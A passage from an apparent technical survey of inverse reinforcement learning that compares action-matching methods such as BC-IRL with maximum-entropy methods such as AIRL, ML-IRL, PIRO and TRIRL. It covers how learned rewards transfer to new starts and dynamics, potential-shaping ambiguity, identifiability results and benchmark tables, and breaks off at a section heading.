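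A policy learns slowly from a flat reward. Suppose a new start is ten moves from the nearest arm of the X, and an untrained policy moves towards or away from the arm with equal probability. It reaches the arm within ten moves about once in 1,024 episodes. All the other episodes earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from them which moves are better. With a bowl-shaped reward, even a single move in the right direction increases the reward.

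Faster learning is still an advantage, since three times as much practice could be expensive on a physical robot, but it doesn't show that a method learned the right goal. An experiment could separate the two by computing the best policy for each frozen reward exactly, so that learning speed didn't matter. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) plans on learned rewards from new start states in this way, using 10×10 grids and a different family of IRL methods.

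Differences in training settings could also have affected learning speed. Szot and colleagues reused each method's reward-learning settings in the transfer tests. On the Fetch task, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward had a constant learning rate of 0.0003, while the rate for those trained on AIRL's reward started at 0.0001 and decayed. If the decay was linear to zero, AIRL's average rate was a sixth of BC-IRL's, and each policy had only a million steps to learn. This may explain part of the gap on the largest cube, but it can't explain the point-mass results, where both methods used the same policy learning rate, or the TriFinger results, where AIRL's was ten times higher.

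### Why the inner loop may matter more than the objective

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain in *EvIL* why the usual IRL objective doesn't favour rewards that are easy to learn from. Suppose we add $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the values of $\Phi$ at the first and last states, and an adjustment to the last step cancels those too. Every policy's total reward therefore stays the same. Since the objective depends only on the difference between the expert's total and the learner's, it doesn't change either.

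The right $\Phi$ can still make learning much easier. Suppose the original reward is $-1$ for each move until the point reaches the goal, and let $\Phi$ be minus the number of moves remaining. A move towards the goal then has a reward of $-1+1=0$, and a move away has a reward of $-1-1=-2$. A single step is now enough to identify the better action, whereas the original reward requires finishing the run.

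Action matching would have the same limitation if the inner loop trained the policy to completion, because a bowl-shaped reward and an X-shaped one that both lead to the expert's actions would have the same outer loss. But BC-IRL measures the loss after one policy update. If the current policy is poor, an update on the bowl moves it closer to the expert's actions, while an update on a flat part of the X does almost nothing. The outer loop therefore favours rewards that improve the policy quickly.

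If this is right, BC-IRL's rewards may transfer better because its outer loop updates the reward using a policy that the inner loop has only partly trained, and not simply because it compares actions. This partial training is also one of the ways BC-IRL differs from maximum entropy. Testing the explanation would require running action matching with a fully trained inner loop and then changing the starts. Szot and colleagues got similar results with more policy updates per reward update, but this doesn't settle the question because they measured performance during reward learning, not transfer.

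On the point-mass task, the reward from the version with a planner in the inner loop also transferred well. New policies ended 0.06 from the goal with familiar starts and 0.07 with new ones, so the good transfer on this task doesn't depend on PPO. But like PPO, the planner improved its actions by gradient steps, so this result doesn't show whether the unfinished inner loop matters.

### An obstacle and a hand-written reward

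BC-IRL's advantage was much less clear when Szot and colleagues put an off-centre obstacle in the point's path. They lengthened each run from 5 steps to 50, provided 100 demonstrations, and allowed 15 million steps for learning the reward and 5 million for training each new policy.

| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, familiar starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
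| BC-IRL | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.60 | 0.79 ± 0.65 |
| Exact maximum entropy | – | 1.07 ± 0.39 | 0.83 ± 0.01 |
| AIRL | 0.62 ± 0.50 | 1.42 ± 0.17 | 1.42 ± 0.18 |
| f-IRL | 0.41 ± 0.35 | 0.61 ± 0.33 | 1.53 ± 0.24 |
| Guided cost learning | 1.30 ± 0.71 | 2.02 ± 0.18 | 2.01 ± 0.18 |

Szot and colleagues conclude that BC-IRL again generalised best, but its lead over exact maximum entropy was only 0.04, and its own results varied by 0.65. Three seeds are too few to establish which of the two is better. The table suggests that BC-IRL transferred better than the three sampled versions of maximum entropy, especially guided cost learning, whose scores were far worse.

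BC-IRL's own policy ended 0.08 from the goal, but new policies trained on its finished reward ended an average of 0.62 from the goal when run from the same starts. The original policy had trained on the reward as it changed, and had three times as much training. Either difference could explain why it did better.

They then compared BC-IRL's reward with two hand-written rewards. One rewarded only reaching the goal, and policies trained on it failed to get closer to the goal. The other rewarded any reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal at each step, and it trained better policies than BC-IRL's reward. This second reward used knowledge of the goal that BC-IRL had to infer, so the result isn't a comparison of learning methods, but it does show that PPO could have done better on this task with a better reward.

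### Sensitivity to learning rates

Stability is harder to compare because Szot and colleagues varied the learning rates only for BC-IRL. The table shows BC-IRL's success rate on the Fetch task with familiar goals.

| Policy learning rate | Reward rate 0.0001 | Reward rate 0.001 | Reward rate 0.01 | Reward rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 96% | 96% | 89% | 71% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
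| 0.01 | 14% | 28% | 11% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 33% | 2% | 32% |

With either of the two lower policy rates, BC-IRL worked well over a hundredfold range of reward rates. Raising the policy rate from 0.001 to 0.01 usually ruined it. Results in the bottom two rows also varied widely between runs. For example, the 33% average has a standard deviation of 55 points, which is possible with three runs only if one almost always succeeded and the other two almost always failed.

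The use of Adam to optimise both the reward and the policy may help explain why the reward rate mattered less. The derivative through a policy update can be very small, but Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which largely removes the effect of an overall change in scale.

During reward learning on the Fetch task, BC-IRL and AIRL needed similar amounts of experience, and AIRL reached 96% on familiar goals. These experiments therefore give no evidence that action matching is more stable than maximum entropy. They show only that BC-IRL works across a reasonably wide range of settings if the policy learning rate is low enough.

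### Later work, 2024–2026

The paper by Szot and colleagues appeared at ICLR 2023, which listed it among the top 25% of papers. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of its comparison or tested BC-IRL directly against newer maximum-entropy methods. Several later papers are relevant to its explanation for why AIRL's rewards transferred poorly.

Sapora and colleagues found that retraining on frozen adversarial rewards can fail even when the task is unchanged. They ran a GAIL-based method with 100 expert trajectories for each of several simulated walking tasks, then trained new policies on the final rewards. On the four-legged "ant", the new policy's true return was negative. On the other tasks, the new policies stopped improving well below the expert's performance. Poor results from new starts may therefore reflect a general problem with retraining, as they apparently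 did for guided cost learning on the point-mass task.

The researchers improved the rewards without switching to action matching. They trained five policies and five discriminators in parallel and averaged the discriminators' rewards, so that more of the state space had a useful reward. They kept trajectories from all the earlier policies as training data, and occasionally replaced a policy with an untrained one so that the discriminators continued to train on early-stage behavior. New policies trained on the resulting rewards did much better, though learning was still slow on some tasks.

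Sapora and colleagues searched for a $\Phi$ that made new policies learn faster. In each of 300 rounds, they trained policies with 64 random variations of $\Phi$ and moved $\Phi$ towards the variations with the best learning curves. The search takes about 19,200 partial training runs, which is practical only in a fast simulator. The shaped rewards then transferred better than cloning or the unshaped rewards, both when 5% of actions were random and when the robots' limbs had different lengths. BC-IRL might produce some of the same benefit with much less computation, but they did not include it in their comparisons.

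Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, also argue that discriminator rewards give too little guidance away from the expert's states. Their method adds an estimate of how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. The estimate is zero on expert states. Elsewhere, training pushes it as high as possible but penalises any drop of more than one step between consecutive states. A policy earns extra reward whenever the estimate falls. On the point-mass task, this would reward movement towards the arms of the X in areas where the reward is otherwise flat.

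The 2023 experiments covered nine navigation and manipulation tasks, with few demonstrations and varied starting or object positions. The method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, compared with 35.9% for GAIL and 26.1% for a version of AIRL. Part of the improvement came from a discriminator trained on demonstrations of related tasks, but adding the distance estimate to GAIL alone helped on three of five tasks. On five tasks, the gap was much smaller with 200 demonstrations. The method succeeded 85% of the time, while cloning, GAIL and one other baseline averaged 70%. The policies were trained in the target environment while the rewards were still changing, so these results concern learning from few demonstrations, not the reuse of a frozen reward.

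*TW-CRL* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a maze where every demonstration had its goal in the same cell. When the goal could be in any cell, GAIL's average return fell from 159 to 55, while that of the paper's own method, which doesn't use action matching, fell from 253 to 221. Again, the policies were trained with the wider range of goals.

Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to disputing that the maximum-entropy objective is at fault. They keep that objective and attribute the instability of adversarial methods to policies that are not yet optimal for the current reward and to discriminators that provide only a local correction to the current policy. They change how the policy and reward updates work together and report that the learned rewards transfer to changed dynamics. They don't test BC-IRL, but their result is evidence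 that maximum entropy can produce a transferable reward even in large continuous control tasks.

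## Which learned rewards can transfer, 2018–2024

The 2023 experiments changed the starts and goals but kept the dynamics the same. Most theory about transfer concerns changes to the dynamics, such as a blocked path or a weaker motor. It also usually assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly and examines what the learner could then infer about the reward, leaving out the effects of small samples and unfinished training.

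Even this much knowledge leaves the reward ambiguous. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why by counting unknowns. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward has 400 values, but the policy has only 300 independent probabilities because the four in each state sum to 1. One number per state therefore remains undetermined, whichever outer objective the learner uses.

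### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described these free numbers in 1999. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the state, called a potential. Potential shaping changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Gleave and Toyer prove that this leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. Let $Q'$ and $V'$ be the soft values for $r'$. Adding $\Phi(s)$ to both sides of the soft Bellman equation gives

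$$Q'(s,a) + \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\big(V'(s') + \Phi(s')\big)\big].$$

This is the soft Bellman equation for the original reward, with $Q'+\Phi$ and $V'+\Phi$ as the soft values. The equation has only one solution, so $Q' = Q-\Phi$ and $V' = V-\Phi$. The policy is unchanged because it depends only on the difference between the soft values, and $Q'-V' = Q-V$.

The proof works for any dynamics, so this kind of shaping is harmless in every environment with the same discount. The trouble starts when a learned reward takes only the state and action as inputs. It can then include only the average potential of the next state under the training dynamics $P$. If the dynamics change to $P'$, the reward differs from a harmless shaping by

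$$\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[\Phi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{P'}[\Phi(s')]\big).$$

This is a bonus for actions that led to high-potential states under the original dynamics. The demonstrations put no limit on $\Phi$, so the bonus can outweigh the true reward. Fu and colleagues used the deterministic version of this argument to explain why learned rewards may fail when the dynamics change.

### A clone disguised as a reward

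Cao and colleagues prove that one can choose any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state, and find exactly one reward that makes the policy soft-optimal with soft values $v$:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big].$$

Setting $v=0$ gives $r = \alpha\log\pi$, and any such policy $\pi$ is soft-optimal for this reward. If all future soft values are zero, the soft value of the current state is also zero, because $\alpha\log\sum_a\pi(a \mid s) = \alpha\log 1 = 0$, and the soft-optimal policy is $\pi$.

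Suppose the expert turns a joint left with probability 0.9 in some state, and $\alpha=1$. The log-policy reward is $-0.11$ for turning left and $-2.30$ for turning right. A policy trained on this reward copies the expert exactly, which maximizes both the action likelihood and the maximum-entropy objective, because the two are identical for soft-optimal policies. If someone then reverses the motor's wiring, the policy still sends the "left" command 90% of the time, and the arm moves away from the goal.

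The maximum-entropy and action-matching objectives each give the same score to every reward in Cao and colleagues' family, so neither can separate the true reward from one that only encodes the expert's policy. With unrestricted state-action rewards, both can produce a reward that reproduces the expert's behavior perfectly but doesn't transfer to new dynamics.

### Which ambiguities matter

Some ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless because the intended use doesn't depend on it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare the ambiguity a data source leaves with the ambiguity a particular use can tolerate. They prove that the soft-optimal policy and the Boltzmann policy on optimal values determine the reward up to exactly the same ambiguity, which consists of potential shaping and any redistribution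 of reward among an action's possible outcomes that preserves the average. The result therefore applies to both objectives, and switching between the two policy models doesn't reduce the ambiguity.

Neither change affects which policies are optimal in the original environment. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that if two rewards have the same optimal policies, they still do when only the start states change. The same is true of new goals if the goal is part of the state. But this assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy in all the states involved. In the 2023 experiments, the new starts and goals were often in regions without demonstrations, so the failures there can be explained without shaping.

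However, Skalse and colleagues prove that under new dynamics, if a reward can depend on the outcome, its expected value is unconstrained for every state and action whose transition probabilities change. In the example of the quick reach past a glass, success and breakage are equally likely, with rewards of 3 and $-100$. Swapping the two rewards doesn't change the average, so it produces the same behaviour. With a better gripper that always succeeds, the true reward for reaching is 3, but the swapped reward is $-100$.

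A reward that does not depend on the outcome avoids this second ambiguity, but the ambiguity from shaping remains. Other kinds of data can constrain the reward further. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited noisy comparisons between trajectory segments would determine the reward for every possible transition if the noise follows a Boltzmann model.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues restricted the learned reward to a function of the state. They proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state and the dynamics satisfy a certain condition, exactly matching the expert's soft-optimal policy recovers the true reward up to a constant.

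Gleave and Toyer give a proof for deterministic dynamics. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two state-only rewards with the same soft-optimal policy, and let $f$ be the difference between their soft values. For every state $s'$ that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step,

$$r'(s) - r(s) + f(s) = \gamma f(s').$$

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so $f$ must have the same value at every state the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, $f$ is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

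Gleave and Toyer point out that a grid can fail this condition if the agent must move to an adjacent cell at every step. If the cells are coloured like a checkerboard, every move from a white cell leads to a black one and vice versa, so white cells are never linked to black ones. Using a construction from Cao and colleagues, one can add 1 to the reward of every white cell and subtract $1/\gamma$ from that of every black cell. After discounting, each bonus cancels against the next penalty, so behaviour doesn't change. But if a new environment lets the agent stand still, it can stay on a white cell and collect the bonus forever, for a discounted total of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. Allowing the agent to stand still during the demonstrations would have linked all the cells and exposed the error. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robot simulations and Atari games satisfy the condition.

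Cao and colleagues found that the condition isn't always enough when outcomes are random. If each state has only one action, random transitions can link all the states, but the expert's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. They proved that the condition is enough if each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on random 16-state problems. With a state-only reward, it recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal under new transition probabilities. With a state-action reward, the new policy was only slightly better than random. In a maze whose walls had moved, state-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal. On a simulated ant with two legs shrunk and disabled, a policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with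 $-59$ for GAIL's unchanged policy and 315 for a policy trained on the true reward.

Restricting the reward to depend only on state can reduce fidelity when the task doesn't change. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward. A state-only reward cannot penalize large torques, which may explain some of the difference.

Any outer loop that exactly matches a soft-optimal expert satisfies the theorem's premise, so the theorem gives maximum entropy no advantage, even though AIRL was designed around that objective. BC-IRL also uses a state-only reward, but its inner loop has little or no entropy, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Cao and colleagues explain that, without entropy, the expert's actions reveal which actions have the highest value but not how much higher that value is.

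### Watching the expert in a second environment

If the reward has to depend on actions, a second environment can help. Suppose an agent can take a reward $x$ now or wait one step for a reward $y$, and all other rewards are zero. With $\alpha=1$, the log-odds of waiting are $\gamma y - x$. If an expert with $\gamma=0.9$ waits 69% of the time, then $0.9y-x=0.8$. The rewards could be $x=1$ and $y=2$, but $x=-0.8$ and $y=0$ fit just as well. If another expert with the same rewards but $\gamma=0.5$ waits half the time, then $0.5y-x=0$, and the only solution to both equations is $x=1$ and $y=2$.

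Cao and colleagues prove a general version, in which two soft-optimal policies for the same reward, under different discounts or dynamics, determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* explains this condition in terms of potentials. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment can give the same result as shaping it with another in the second. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies pairs of experts who share a reward.

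A deadline can help identify the reward, much as a second environment can. If the final state has no reward of its own, the expert's choices on the last step depend only on the immediate reward of each action, while earlier choices also depend on the future. Cao and colleagues prove that comparing last-step and earlier choices can identify the reward up to a constant if it doesn't change over time, the agent can reach every state, and its actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

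These results apply to both objectives because they start from policies the learner already knows. In practice, finding two experts who share a reward may be the harder requirement.

### When the experts' policies are only approximately known

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that two environments can meet the condition and still be almost useless for identifying the reward. In their example, the true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state, so the expert acts at random whatever the reward is. In the second, a single action has a tiny effect. Exact knowledge of both experts' policies would identify the reward, but with a small error in the estimated policies, the learner might recover the true reward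 multiplied by $-1$. Both experts look nearly optimal under this reversed reward. In a third environment, where the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, a policy trained on the reversed reward falls 4.81 short of the optimum.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each environment has a set of reward changes that its expert's behaviour can't reveal, namely the shapings under its dynamics. Apart from constants, which are always in both sets, the smallest angle $\vartheta$ between the two sets measures how much the second environment adds. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, they prove that the new policy's shortfall under any dynamics is at most

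$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\vartheta/2)},$$

where $c$ depends on the problem. Reducing the angle from 90° to 10° makes the bound 66 times larger. In a gridworld with two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle and improved transfer, as the theorem predicts.

The bound can be too loose to be useful. With ordinary entropy, it contains the factor $\exp(2R/(\alpha(1-\gamma)))$, where $R$ is the largest reward. For $R=\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this factor alone is about 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the bound as a worst case. They also prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to sufficiently similar dynamics. This result may be more relevant when a robot's motor is slightly worn than when the reward is transferred to a new robot.

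Their theorems cover both objectives. The theorems assume a bound on the expert's shortfall under the learned reward, which is the maximum-entropy loss up to a constant. They prove that this shortfall equals a divergence between the expert's behaviour and the learned policy's. For ordinary entropy, the divergence is the discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence over the expert's states, which is the action-likelihood loss up to a constant. Squared error on a policy's mean action doesn't provide the same guarantee.

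*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a leader who changes the environment in which a follower learns. The leader needs the follower's soft values to predict how the follower will respond to a change, but shaping shifts those values by an arbitrary potential. Each of the leader's updates changes the follower's dynamics, which provides the additional environments. Kusaka and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, combining estimates from sufficiently diverse dynamics removes the shaping error. With finite data, they discard directions in which the combined features vary too little for a reliable estimate. Their method uses maximum causal entropy, but shaping would cause the same problem for rewards learned by action matching.

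### If the expert doesn't follow the assumed model

All these guarantees assume that the learner has the right model of how the expert chooses actions. Skalse and Abate work out which errors in this model are harmless when data is unlimited.

| Learner's model of the expert | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
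| Boltzmann on optimal values | Any expert who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal | Wrong temperature, and some others with no simple description | Wrong temperature |

The middle column favours the Boltzmann policy, which action matching can use and maximum entropy cannot. Suppose the arm can pass an obstacle by one route on the left or two on the right, and each route on the right earns 0.1 more reward than the left one. A Boltzmann expert goes right 52.5% of the time. A soft-optimal expert would go right two thirds of the time if all three routes were equally good, so a learner that assumes soft-optimality infers that each route on the right is worse by 0.59. The optimal policy for the learned reward therefore goes left.

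Label bias can cause the opposite mistake. If the left route is better by 0.1, a soft-optimal expert still goes right 64% of the time, so the Boltzmann learner wrongly infers that the right route is better. The Boltzmann learner's advantage therefore depends on experts usually choosing the best action. Action matching with a soft-optimal policy has the same weakness as maximum entropy.

None of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner assumes the wrong discount or dynamics. For example, a shaping term that doesn't affect the policy at $\gamma=0.99$ adds a reward of $0.04\,\Phi(s')$ at $\gamma=0.95$. Skalse and Abate find this surprising for the discount, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily. They expect small errors to matter less, but leave that analysis to future work.

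### The right optimum or faster learning

A reward can transfer in the sense that its optimal policy is right in the new setting, or in the sense that a new policy learns quickly from it. The two can conflict. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation shows that the log-policy reward is the true reward shaped with the expert's own soft values:

$$\alpha\log\pi_E(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{soft}}(s')\big] - V_{\text{soft}}(s).$$

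In the original environment, a new policy can learn from this reward without looking ahead, because maximising the immediate reward plus entropy in each state reproduces the expert. But the same reward made the arm with the reversed motor move away from its goal.

*EvIL*, by Sapora and colleagues, concerns the second sense. Its search for a potential that speeds up retraining is compatible with Fu and colleagues' effort to remove shaping. If the potential is a separate term that uses the actual next state, it doesn't change the optimal policy under any dynamics with the same discount. A potential learned in an old maze might slow learning by pulling the agent towards a path that is now blocked, but the best route would still have the highest total reward. AIRL's shaping term also has this form, so one could keep it for retraining if the state-only part is correct.

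With a fully trained inner loop, neither objective favours rewards that are easy to learn from. BC-IRL's short inner loop may favour them, but its state-only reward cannot represent the shaping terms that most potentials produce. Its bowl-shaped reward is therefore unlikely to be a shaped version of AIRL's X-shaped one. If the point on the plane can stand still, the two rewards should produce different soft-optimal policies somewhere, because standing still would link nearby positions. Demonstrations from the empty regions between the arms of the X could then help identify which reward is closer to the true one.

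## Making the outer loop stable and affordable, 2022–2026

Several methods published since 2022 try to correct the reward reliably without solving the inner loop each time or relying on a policy that lags far behind the reward. Most keep an entropy-regularised inner loop, which makes maximum entropy and action likelihood the same objective, so they differ mainly in how they connect the two loops.

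### One policy step, one reward step

Zeng and colleagues maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions in the outer loop and train an entropy-regularised policy in the inner loop. Their algorithm, ML-IRL (maximum-likelihood IRL), takes one step of each in turn:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with one that picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$.
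3. Take one trajectory from the expert's data and sample one from the new policy.
4. Move the reward's parameters in the direction $\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta$ along the expert's trajectory minus the same sum along the policy's.

If the policy were soft-optimal for the current reward, step 4 would on average follow the gradient of the action likelihood. Unlike BC-IRL, ML-IRL therefore doesn't need to differentiate through the policy update, but its policy must stay close to soft-optimal as the reward changes.

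Let $e_k$ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the current policy's soft Q-function and the soft-optimal one in round $k$. Zeng and colleagues show that

$$e_k \le \gamma\,e_{k-1} + 2L\,\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the soft-optimal values change with the reward's parameters. Each policy step shrinks the gap by a factor of $\gamma$, and each reward step can widen it. If every reward step has length $\delta$, the gap settles at or below $2L\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $200L\delta$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Smaller reward steps reduce the lag in proportion.

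Zeng and colleagues choose a reward step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ for a run of $K$ rounds. They prove that the average squared gradient of the likelihood then shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt K$. At exactly that rate, halving the typical size of the gradient takes 16 times as many rounds. For neural-network rewards, the proof guarantees only that the gradient gets close to zero, which could happen at a poor local optimum. For linear rewards, such a point is the global optimum. The proof also assumes exact soft Q-values, whereas the experiments used a few updates of soft actor-critic.

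The table shows returns on five simulated walking and running tasks after training on one demonstration, as a fraction of the expert's return and averaged over six seeds. IQ-Learn learns only a soft Q-function and computes the reward from it afterwards.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
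| f-IRL | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| ML-IRL, state-only reward | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| ML-IRL, state-action reward | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

ML-IRL did much better than GAIL but only slightly better than f-IRL. Like ML-IRL, f-IRL alternates between policy and reward steps, but it has no convergence guarantee, so ML-IRL's guarantee made little visible difference here.

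The methods differed more in transfer. Zeng and colleagues used each method to learn a reward from a healthy four-legged ant, then trained a new policy on that reward for an ant with disabled legs. The new policies scored 188 with ML-IRL's state-only reward, 156 with f-IRL's, 130 with AIRL's and $-1$ with IQ-Learn's, compared with 320 for a policy trained on the true reward. Zeng and colleagues attribute IQ-Learn's failure to its Q-function, which mixes the reward with the dynamics of the original ant.

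### Limiting how far the reward can move

ML-IRL's guarantee concerns the average over a run, so the likelihood can still fall from one round to the next. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, set out to make it rise every time. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the action likelihood, and let $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ be the expert's return under a new reward minus the old policy's return plus entropy under that reward. The second quantity is easy to compute because the policy stays fixed. The two have the same value and slope at the old reward, and for a finite set of actions

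$$\ell(\theta) \ge \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) - C\max_{s,a}\big|r_\theta(s,a)-r_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big|.$$

Choosing the reward that maximises the right side and then solving the inner loop exactly never lowers the likelihood. Chen, Zou and colleagues call this procedure Trust Region Reward Optimization.

With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, however, the constant $C$ is about 2.7 billion. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the expert's return and the old policy's return can each change by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. So $\ell_{\text{old}}$ rises by at most $200\delta$, while the penalty can be as large as 2.7 billion times $\delta$. The formula for $C$ always gives more than $2/(1-\gamma)$, so the right side is always highest at the old reward. Following the procedure literally would therefore never change the reward, and the likelihood would avoid falling only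 by staying constant. Chen, Zou and colleagues mention that the bound may peak at the old reward, but treat this as outside the paper's scope.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the likelihood's gradient changes at a bounded rate, so any small enough step along the exact gradient raises the likelihood. In practice, it is hard to get an accurate gradient and to know how small the step must be.

The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces $C$ with an adjustable weight $\mu$, and replaces the largest reward change with the square root of the summed squared changes on sampled states and actions. It raises $\mu$ for the next round if the reward moves much further than a target distance, and lowers $\mu$ if the reward moves much less. Each round includes several iterations of soft actor-critic and several reward steps. With one of each and $\mu=0$, the procedure would match ML-IRL's.

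Chen, Zou and colleagues compared the algorithms on nine tasks, using one demonstration per task except for the pen task, which had ten. The scores are average true returns over five runs.

| Task | Expert | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
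| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 35.6 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 26.9 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | −251 | 254 |

PIRO's advantage was modest on the walking tasks, where ML-IRL was already close to the expert, and much larger on the maze and pen tasks. Some of PIRO's maze curves still fluctuated. The experiments also don't separate the effect of limiting reward changes from the effect of the additional policy training in each round, which would reduce the lag by itself.

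The other baselines give some reason for caution when comparing methods across papers. f-IRL scored 980 on the ant in this study but 4,572 in Zeng and colleagues' study, although both studies used an expert with a return of 5,926. Chen, Zou and colleagues standardised batch sizes and the number of training steps, which may have suited some methods better than others.

### Moving the reward back to match the policy

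Most methods reduce the lag by training the policy more or slowing the reward down. Diwan and colleagues instead let the policy move only a short distance, then change the reward so that this policy is exactly soft-optimal for it. Their method, Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning (TRIRL), begins each round with a policy $\pi$ that is soft-optimal for the reward $r$, and proposes the new reward

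$$\tilde r = r + \varepsilon\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi} - r\right).$$

Here $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the discounted frequencies of state-action pairs for the expert and the policy, $\varepsilon$ is the step size, and $\beta$ is the weight on matching the expert relative to entropy. The inner loop maximises $\tilde r$ plus entropy while limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy. Enforcing this limit gives a multiplier $\eta$, which is larger when the limit constrains the policy more.

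Diwan and colleagues show that the restricted policy is the unrestricted soft-optimal policy for

$$\frac{\tilde r + \eta\log\pi}{1+\eta}.$$

Since $\pi$ was soft-optimal for $r$, $\log\pi$ equals $r$ plus a potential-shaping term, which doesn't affect the policy. TRIRL can therefore replace the fraction with $(\tilde r+\eta r)/(1+\eta)$, which is the original reward after a step of size $\varepsilon/(1+\eta)$ in the proposed direction. TRIRL keeps this corrected reward.

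For example, suppose a one-step task has two actions with equal rewards, so the policy chooses each half the time. The proposed reward makes the first action better by 2, and an unrestricted policy would choose it 88% of the time. If $\eta=3$, the restricted policy chooses it 62% of the time. That is the soft-optimal policy for a difference of 0.5, so TRIRL reduces the difference from 2 to 0.5. Without this correction, the next round would start with a reward difference four times as large as the one that matches its policy.

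Diwan and colleagues prove that small enough steps in the proposed direction improve their objective. The proof assumes the frequencies are known exactly. In practice, a classifier estimates $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, and they acknowledge that the guarantees do not carry over perfectly. Because each reward adds to the last, the full reward depends on every classifier trained so far. TRIRL keeps roughly the last 100 and fits a single network to the earlier ones.

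On eight walking and running tasks with 20 seeds each, TRIRL had a normalised score of 0.79, compared with 0.33 for GAIL and 0.17 for AIRL. These are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. GAIL with the same limit on policy updates did poorly, and so did TRIRL without the reward correction, which supports the explanation. A nearly perfect classifier usually ruins adversarial training, but TRIRL worked well with one because a more accurate classifier gives it a better estimate of the ratio it needs.

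Diwan and colleagues tested transfer by training new policies on frozen rewards in environments with changed dynamics. TRIRL's rewards produced normalised scores of 0.96 in a flipped maze and 0.89 on an ant with disabled legs, compared with 0.06 and 0.42 for AIRL. On a two-legged cheetah, they produced 0.63 with a headwind but only 0.30 under Martian gravity. These tests used a version of TRIRL whose reward was linear in features, so suitable features may explain some of the good transfer, as with the taxi model's road types.

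### Differentiating through a finished inner loop

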